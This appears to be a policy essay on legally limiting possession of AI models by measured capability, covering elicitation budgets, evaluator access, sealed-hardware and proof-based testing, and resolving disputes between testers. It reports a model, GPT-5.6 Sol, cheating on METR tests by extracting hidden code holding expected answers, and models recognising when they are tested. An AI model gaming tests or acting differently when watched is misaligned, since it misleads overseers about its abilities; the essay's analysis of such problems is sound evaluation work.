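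METR found much smaller effects in software engineering. It reports a model's results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple programs for running models with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Neither specialised program was clearly better. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's program came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamplings of the data, about what chance would produce. Giving that model 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its preliminary score.

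METR's result is good evidence that a competent tester doesn't always need elaborate software. It doesn't contradict AISI's results for hacking, because the tasks were different and METR's starting budget was already large. METR's staff also think many other tests stop too early. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* cites a set of machine-learning problems on which a model spends at most a few dollars, though a person's labour for each would cost hundreds. On another test, some models stop after two to four hours when they could use ten.

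The size of the error therefore depends on the subject. An inspector with a small budget might rate a model's medical knowledge correctly but badly underestimate its hacking ability. None of these experiments measured how much extra effort adds to a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

### Abilities a model does not show

A low score can keep a model legal, so its holder has a reason to want one, and an inspector can't assume that the score reflects everything the model can do. The inspector can check by training the model further. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already.

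Two results suggest that light training can bring out ability that a model doesn't use when simply asked, though neither involved a dangerous ability. In April 2026, METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples that taught them to follow instructions about how to write out their reasoning. The models' average success at following such instructions rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent on tasks different from those in the training. Davidson and colleagues review an earlier case, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The extra training used about 0.3 per cent of the original compute and greatly improved how people rated the answers, so GPT-3 apparently had a lot of ability that it hadn't been using. However, the training produced no gain on many standard language tests.

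Training a model further before testing it can mislead an inspector in two ways. Different training might have raised a score that stayed low, and a score that rose may reflect something the model learned from the inspector's training. In the s1 experiment, training on a thousand examples nearly doubled a Qwen model's mathematics score, probably by both drawing out existing ability and teaching the model something new. The distinction matters less for a possession limit than it would to a scientist, because a holder could do the same training. The amount of training and expertise required matters more. If a few hours on 16 chips would make a model dangerous, the law should treat it as dangerous already.

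AI systems are also now typically aware when somebody is testing them, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. But when METR ran GPT-5 with OpenAI's programming software, the model seemed not to realise that the process was fully automated, and often finished a test by offering further help to a user who did not exist.

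This is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. It would undermine a capability test if a model that recognised the test then made less effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did something different and cheated to get a higher score. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated its time horizon in three ways:

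| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol's legal status would depend on how the test scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a test of ordinary programming but less sense for a hacking test, because much of hacking is finding unintended ways into a system.

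### Test scores and real help

METR is running short of tasks hard enough for the best models, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. AISI has the same problem. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking tests, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

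A shortage of hard tasks in a capability test is a bigger problem for people tracking AI progress than for a possession limit, because a regulator doesn't need to know exactly how far a model is above the legal cut-off. If the cut-off is a four-hour task and the test includes plenty of eight-hour and twelve-hour tasks, a model that passes them all is clearly covered by the limit. The regulator needs harder tasks only when the cut-off is close to the hardest tasks in the test.

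A high score can also exaggerate what a model can do outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their scores fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic marking.

The gap is especially important in biology, where a limit may depend on how much a model helps a novice. Two studies from February 2026 measured this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet as they answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. The study gives the benefit as 4.16 times, which is a ratio of odds. The gain was largest on one coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and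 0.17 without. On long written questions about virology, the two groups did about equally well. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so these novices were not getting the models' best performance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory, in the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind at the time. Access to AI models did not improve the main outcome, which was whether novices could complete a sequence of tasks modelled on a standard genetic-engineering procedure. Access did help them complete one task in the sequence, growing cells, in less time and with fewer attempts. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less, and AI users were less confident in the models' usefulness in the eighth week than in the second.

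Too few people in either group completed the whole sequence for the trial to detect a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. But it is good evidence that answering experts' questions and helping a beginner at the bench are different abilities. Test writers often phrase questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use.

A possession limit based on scores from written biology tests would probably restrict some models that give novices little practical help. A ban on possessing a model should also require some evidence from laboratory work.

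### The same weights in January and June

Suppose a law restricts possession of models that can succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. In January, the regulator tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per task and finds that it reaches that success rate only on tasks of up to two hours, so people may keep it. In June, the regulator repeats the test with 50 million tokens per task, and the result rises to 14 hours. Everyone who holds the model is now breaking the law, even though its weights haven't changed.

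*More compute, more capability*, from AISI, gives those two figures as real estimates for the best models. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. AISI also found that newer models benefit more from larger budgets. This is part of what Ansari describes as capability moving from training to deployment.

A score can also change because the testers improve their methods. In January 2026, METR moved to a new set of tasks and recalculated its results for 14 existing models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the mistake tended to make the strongest models' 50 per cent time horizons too long and generally made the 80 per cent ones too short.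 Either change could have moved a model across a nearby legal cut-off.

One answer is for the law to fix the elicitation standard by specifying the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and the statistical method. A model that passed would remain legal until the standard changed, so holders would know whether they could keep it. But the standard would become less realistic as people found better methods and tokens became cheaper.

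AISI is working on a way to choose the token budget by raising it until the model stops solving harder tasks. This could be expensive for hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues treat a performance curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than one percentage point. All ten models they examined on 71 hacking tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

Lawmakers could instead base the standard on what an attacker would pay. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a model with a 2 per cent success rate costs an average of $500 per success. A regulator could restrict models that complete a specified attack for less than a set amount, but it would still need many runs to estimate the cost. Fifty runs would cost $500, and even if all of them failed, the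 attack might cost only about $170 per success.

A second answer is to retest models regularly. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost only about $3,600 at AISI's average price. But METR needs at least one or two weeks to test each model, because software breaks and people have to review suspected cheating. When METR changed its tasks, it recalculated scores for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the rest were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software that ran them.

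A regulator would therefore have to keep old weights and working software to run them. It also couldn't assume that an older model was harmless because a newer one had passed. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. If a retest puts a model over the cut-off, its holders should get notice and time to comply, as they would if officials lowered a compute threshold.

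The remaining answer is to add a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer" and would apply protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. METR did something similar when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes, then projected six months of further development and compared the result with what a serious threat would require. That margin allowed for the model's successors, but a possession limit would need a margin for improvements in how people use the same weights.

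Defenders of capability limits can answer much of the criticism of tests by pointing out that regulators can correct for an error that is consistent and known. If better elicitation typically doubles a model's time horizon, a regulator who wants to restrict models at eight hours can set the cut-off at a measured four hours.

In hacking tests, the error from a limited token budget is regular enough to estimate. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of some 4.6 doublings. A regulator who measured 5 per cent at 2 million tokens and about 10 per cent at 4 million could forecast the score at 50 million without doing the longer runs. Telling 5 per cent from 10 per cent reliably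 would take several hundred runs at each budget, though the runs would be short.

Adding a margin to test scores is a weaker answer where nobody has measured the error. With a larger token budget, HealthBench scores hardly changed, while the time horizon of the best models in AISI's hacking tests grew sevenfold. A single margin would therefore be too large for some subjects and too small for others. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, a margin based on last year's models may also be too small for this year's. For biological weapons, the regulator would have to guess both how much elicitation adds to a score and how well a score on a written test reflects the practical help a model can give.

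According to MIRI, nobody knows how capable existing models are, partly because elicitation is poor and test results are only weakly linked to real-world performance. It prefers to limit compute. But a compute threshold also needs a margin to allow for better training methods, and estimates of how fast that margin must grow range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tester can at least reduce the uncertainty about a particular model by spending more on testing it.

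The three answers suit different decisions. A fixed, published test is the fairest basis for deciding whether someone may keep a model, because holders can know the result in advance. Retesting can add models to the restricted list later, after notice. A wide margin makes most sense before a developer publishes new weights, because a later retest can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

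## Who runs the tests and whose result counts

Someone has to run the tests for a capability limit, and two competent testers can get different results from the same weights. The tester could be the model's holder, a private assessor, a national institute, an international body or a rival government. The holder has the best access but wants a result below the limit. A rival government has no wish to protect the holder, but no developer would willingly give it the weights.

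### The holder and the assessors it lets in

A developer has the weights, versions of the model without refusals, and staff who know how to get the best performance from it, but it also has the most to lose if the tests show that the model is dangerous. Most other holders couldn't test their models, because people who download a model rarely have the skills and no regulator would send them test questions about growing viruses.

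A developer can describe its own results accurately and still mislead readers. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both are accurate descriptions of 1.97.

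METR could make this comparison because Anthropic invited it in. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so even with exceptional access METR could not say with confidence whether the pace had more or less than doubled.

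Readers can't check METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

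Anthropic's reason is plausible, since Mowshowitz reports that METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different assessor might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't judge which interpretation is best. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Under a possession limit, a court could similarly demand the full evidence and examine it in private.

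METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement had no legal effect, because the threshold is Anthropic's own and Anthropic decides when it has crossed it.

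The terms assessors work under have been changing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The assessment came out three weeks later, heavily redacted, so an assessor can be free to publish its verdict but not its reasons.

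Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things Anthropic looks for in evaluators, which excludes those who own shares in the company. An invited assessor still depends on the company for its next invitation. There is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

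According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few other organisations have comparable experience, so if a law required two independent assessors for every model, a second skilled assessor might be hard to find.

### Governments as testers

A government can test a model without asking its developer if the weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has done this with several Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but lagged behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks, compared its combined scores with those of the best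 public models over time, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

A lag in months is useful for comparing countries, but it doesn't show whether a model is capable enough to justify limiting who can possess it. An eight-month lag in April 2026 points back to August 2025, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its safeguards for High biological capability. A model can therefore be well behind the frontier and still be near a level of ability that worried a leading developer. CAISI's combined score doesn't show how near, because a model's lag in biology may be larger or smaller than its lag in programming.

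Critics can also question CAISI's neutrality. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says that CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan and is a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in the government. An office with these duties might have an incentive to find Chinese models weak, which would discourage people from using them, or dangerous, which would justify restrictions. This doesn't make its results wrong. Because the models' weights are public, anyone, including a Chinese institute, can repeat the parts of its evaluation that use public benchmarks, though outsiders can't repeat tests that use secret questions.

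This kind of testing also comes late. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking after Moonshot had published the weights. To test a closed model before release, a government needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Britain's AISI tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under a law. A developer that expected a bad result could therefore decline.

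Institutes in different countries have begun to test models together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. These subjects were sensible for a trial, but they left out the harder task of sharing tests for hacking or biological weapons. The institutes would also need to agree on settings before comparing results, since changing only the token budget changed AISI's estimate of the best models' hacking ability sevenfold.

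An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would probably be the easiest for rival states to accept, but it would start with the least access and skill. It would have to recruit staff from the same few companies and institutes, and its member states would have to trust those staff with one another's model weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

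### What an inspector must see

A compute inspector and a capability inspector both need things a developer would rather keep private. The table lists the main ones for a model its developer still holds.

| | Compute inspector | Capability inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Must see | Training logs, chip and billing records, code, amount of data | The weights, or access deep enough to remove refusals, add tools and train the model further |
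| Must also confirm | That the records belong to this file and leave out no training | That this is the model the holder uses |
| Brings secrets of its own | Hardly any | Test questions and answers |
| Worst leak | The developer's training methods | The model itself |

An inspector testing a model's capabilities needs more than the developer's ordinary online service, because that service includes the safeguards. But before giving deeper access, the developer has to consider whether the inspector's computers are as secure as its own.

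Attackers already target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses. These attackers would have had much more to gain from an assessor that kept copies of unreleased weights.

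Developers don't want to hand over their models, but testers also have reason to keep their questions secret. A good biology test contains practical laboratory advice, some of which would help the people the law is meant to stop. Developers could also train on published questions, which would make the results worthless.

Compute inspectors avoid the second problem but not the first. Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as compute and training details, for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that American, European and British policies have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Chips that metered their own work could help, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

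The choice of inspector therefore matters more for capability tests than for compute counts. Given honest and complete records, two compute inspectors should usually agree to within about a factor of two, and they have little left to argue about once a law has defined what to count. A capability inspector has to make many more choices, such as how to score the cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol so hard for METR to measure.

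### Testing a model without taking it away

Sealed hardware could protect both the weights and the questions. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would send its encrypted weights to this area, and the tester would send the questions. The chip would run an agreed program and release only the score and a signature showing which program it ran. This adds much less computation to a test than cryptographic proof does.

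Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, though, and a Chinese developer may not trust a chip designed by Nvidia. Someone with physical access might also extract secrets by measuring the chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that no equipment can resist every attack, so governments should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. Sealing the test also makes it less reliable, because an inspector who sees only a score can't check for broken software or cheating. Letting the inspector read the model's answers would allow those checks but reveal more about the model.

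Cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets the holder of a model prove that particular weights produced a particular reply. The holder first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, matches only one set of weights, then runs the model and produces a proof for each reply. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the proof reveals nothing about the weights, and regulators could use the method to check that a company was serving only approved models.

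Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion at a time. Making the commitment takes 39 minutes. After that, FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100, using 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model alone. Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, and the proof for a request of that length is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

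These costs are low enough for a short written test. For 300 questions that each use the full 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take

300 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 2,800 seconds,

or about 47 minutes. The tester would receive 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in under an hour and a half. A hacking test is a different matter. At the same speed, proving a single run of 50 million tokens would take more than five days, and the limit of 1,024 tokens rules it out anyway. Many current models also write far more than 1,024 tokens of reasoning before they answer one difficult question.

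FlashProve hides the weights from the tester, but the holder still sees the questions because it has to run the model on them. FlashProve proves only which weights produced the answers, so a holder could commit to a deliberately weakened version, keep a better one elsewhere, and still give valid proofs. The software also needs more checking. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the method is sound, but won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

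Proofs are most useful after an inspector has thoroughly tested a set of weights, because the company could then prove that it is serving that model and no other. They add little when officials seize a server, since the inspector can then run the model directly.

### What companies and governments have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved.

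The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. The accord would also do little to settle who may hold a model, because the external auditor assesses a company's controls, and a company with excellent controls may still hold a very dangerous model.

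Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything clear to audit. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it, so an auditor has to rely on judgement that outsiders can't examine. This objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking, where testers can at least watch a model break into a computer.

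Illinois has gone further than the accord. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits would let outsiders examine developers regularly, but the requirement doesn't cover someone who has only downloaded or stolen a model.

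The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but have published nothing about testing each other's models. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. A joint limit on possession would require much more, including agreement on whose tests each country would accept.

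### Deciding a dispute

Apparent conflicts between testers are sometimes only chance. Suppose a law restricts any model that succeeds in at least half its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. An American institute records 56 successes in 100 attempts, and a Chinese one records 44. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.071.

The gap of 0.12 is about 1.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The institutes should run more attempts before either blames the other. If they made 400 attempts each and got the same percentages, chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand, and they should look for a difference in tools, prompts or scoring. They would save time by agreeing on these before the test and having each institute supply half the questions,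 so that neither could prepare a model for all of them.

When the two sides' test results still conflict, a success should usually count for more than a failure, because a failure may only mean that the tester ran the test badly. In hacking tests, the other side can verify a success by repeating the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the target computer. If the commands work, it hardly matters that its own tester failed.

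A high score on a written biology test is hard to verify. Suppose each tester has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting a harmless model over the limit, and any one result is enough to restrict it. With two independent testers, a harmless model will be restricted 9.75 per cent of the time, and with five, 23 per cent. A high score that nobody has repeated could justify temporary secure storage, but it shouldn't be enough to convict someone.

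The burden of proof could depend on what is at stake. Someone who wants to publish new weights should have to show that they are safe, while in a prosecution for possession the state should have to prove that the model has the restricted capability. The defendant's own experts should be able to see the secret test questions in confidence. A developer that refuses access or redacts evidence should not benefit from the missing information, because withholding the weights would otherwise become the best defence. Similarly, the law can presume that a model without compute records is over the compute threshold.

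The dispute also needs a deadline. METR takes one or two weeks to test a model, so 60 days would leave time for two institutes to test in parallel and a third to repeat the tasks on which their results differed. Until the deadline, existing holders could keep the model in secure storage without copying it. If the deadline passed without a decision, restrictions on existing holders would end, because the state would have had time to prove its case. Unpublished weights would stay unpublished so that a developer could not benefit from delaying the decision.

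Between rival states, what happens to a model when they disagree about its safety matters more than the testing procedure. Either country can block the other's models if a model stays restricted until both agree that it is safe, and can protect its own if a model stays legal until both agree that it is dangerous. Similarly, emergency changes to the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty lapse unless both countries approve them. The countries could avoid deadlock by promising in advance to accept a third tester's result. They would have to choose that tester before a particular model was in dispute, while neither knew whose model would come up first.
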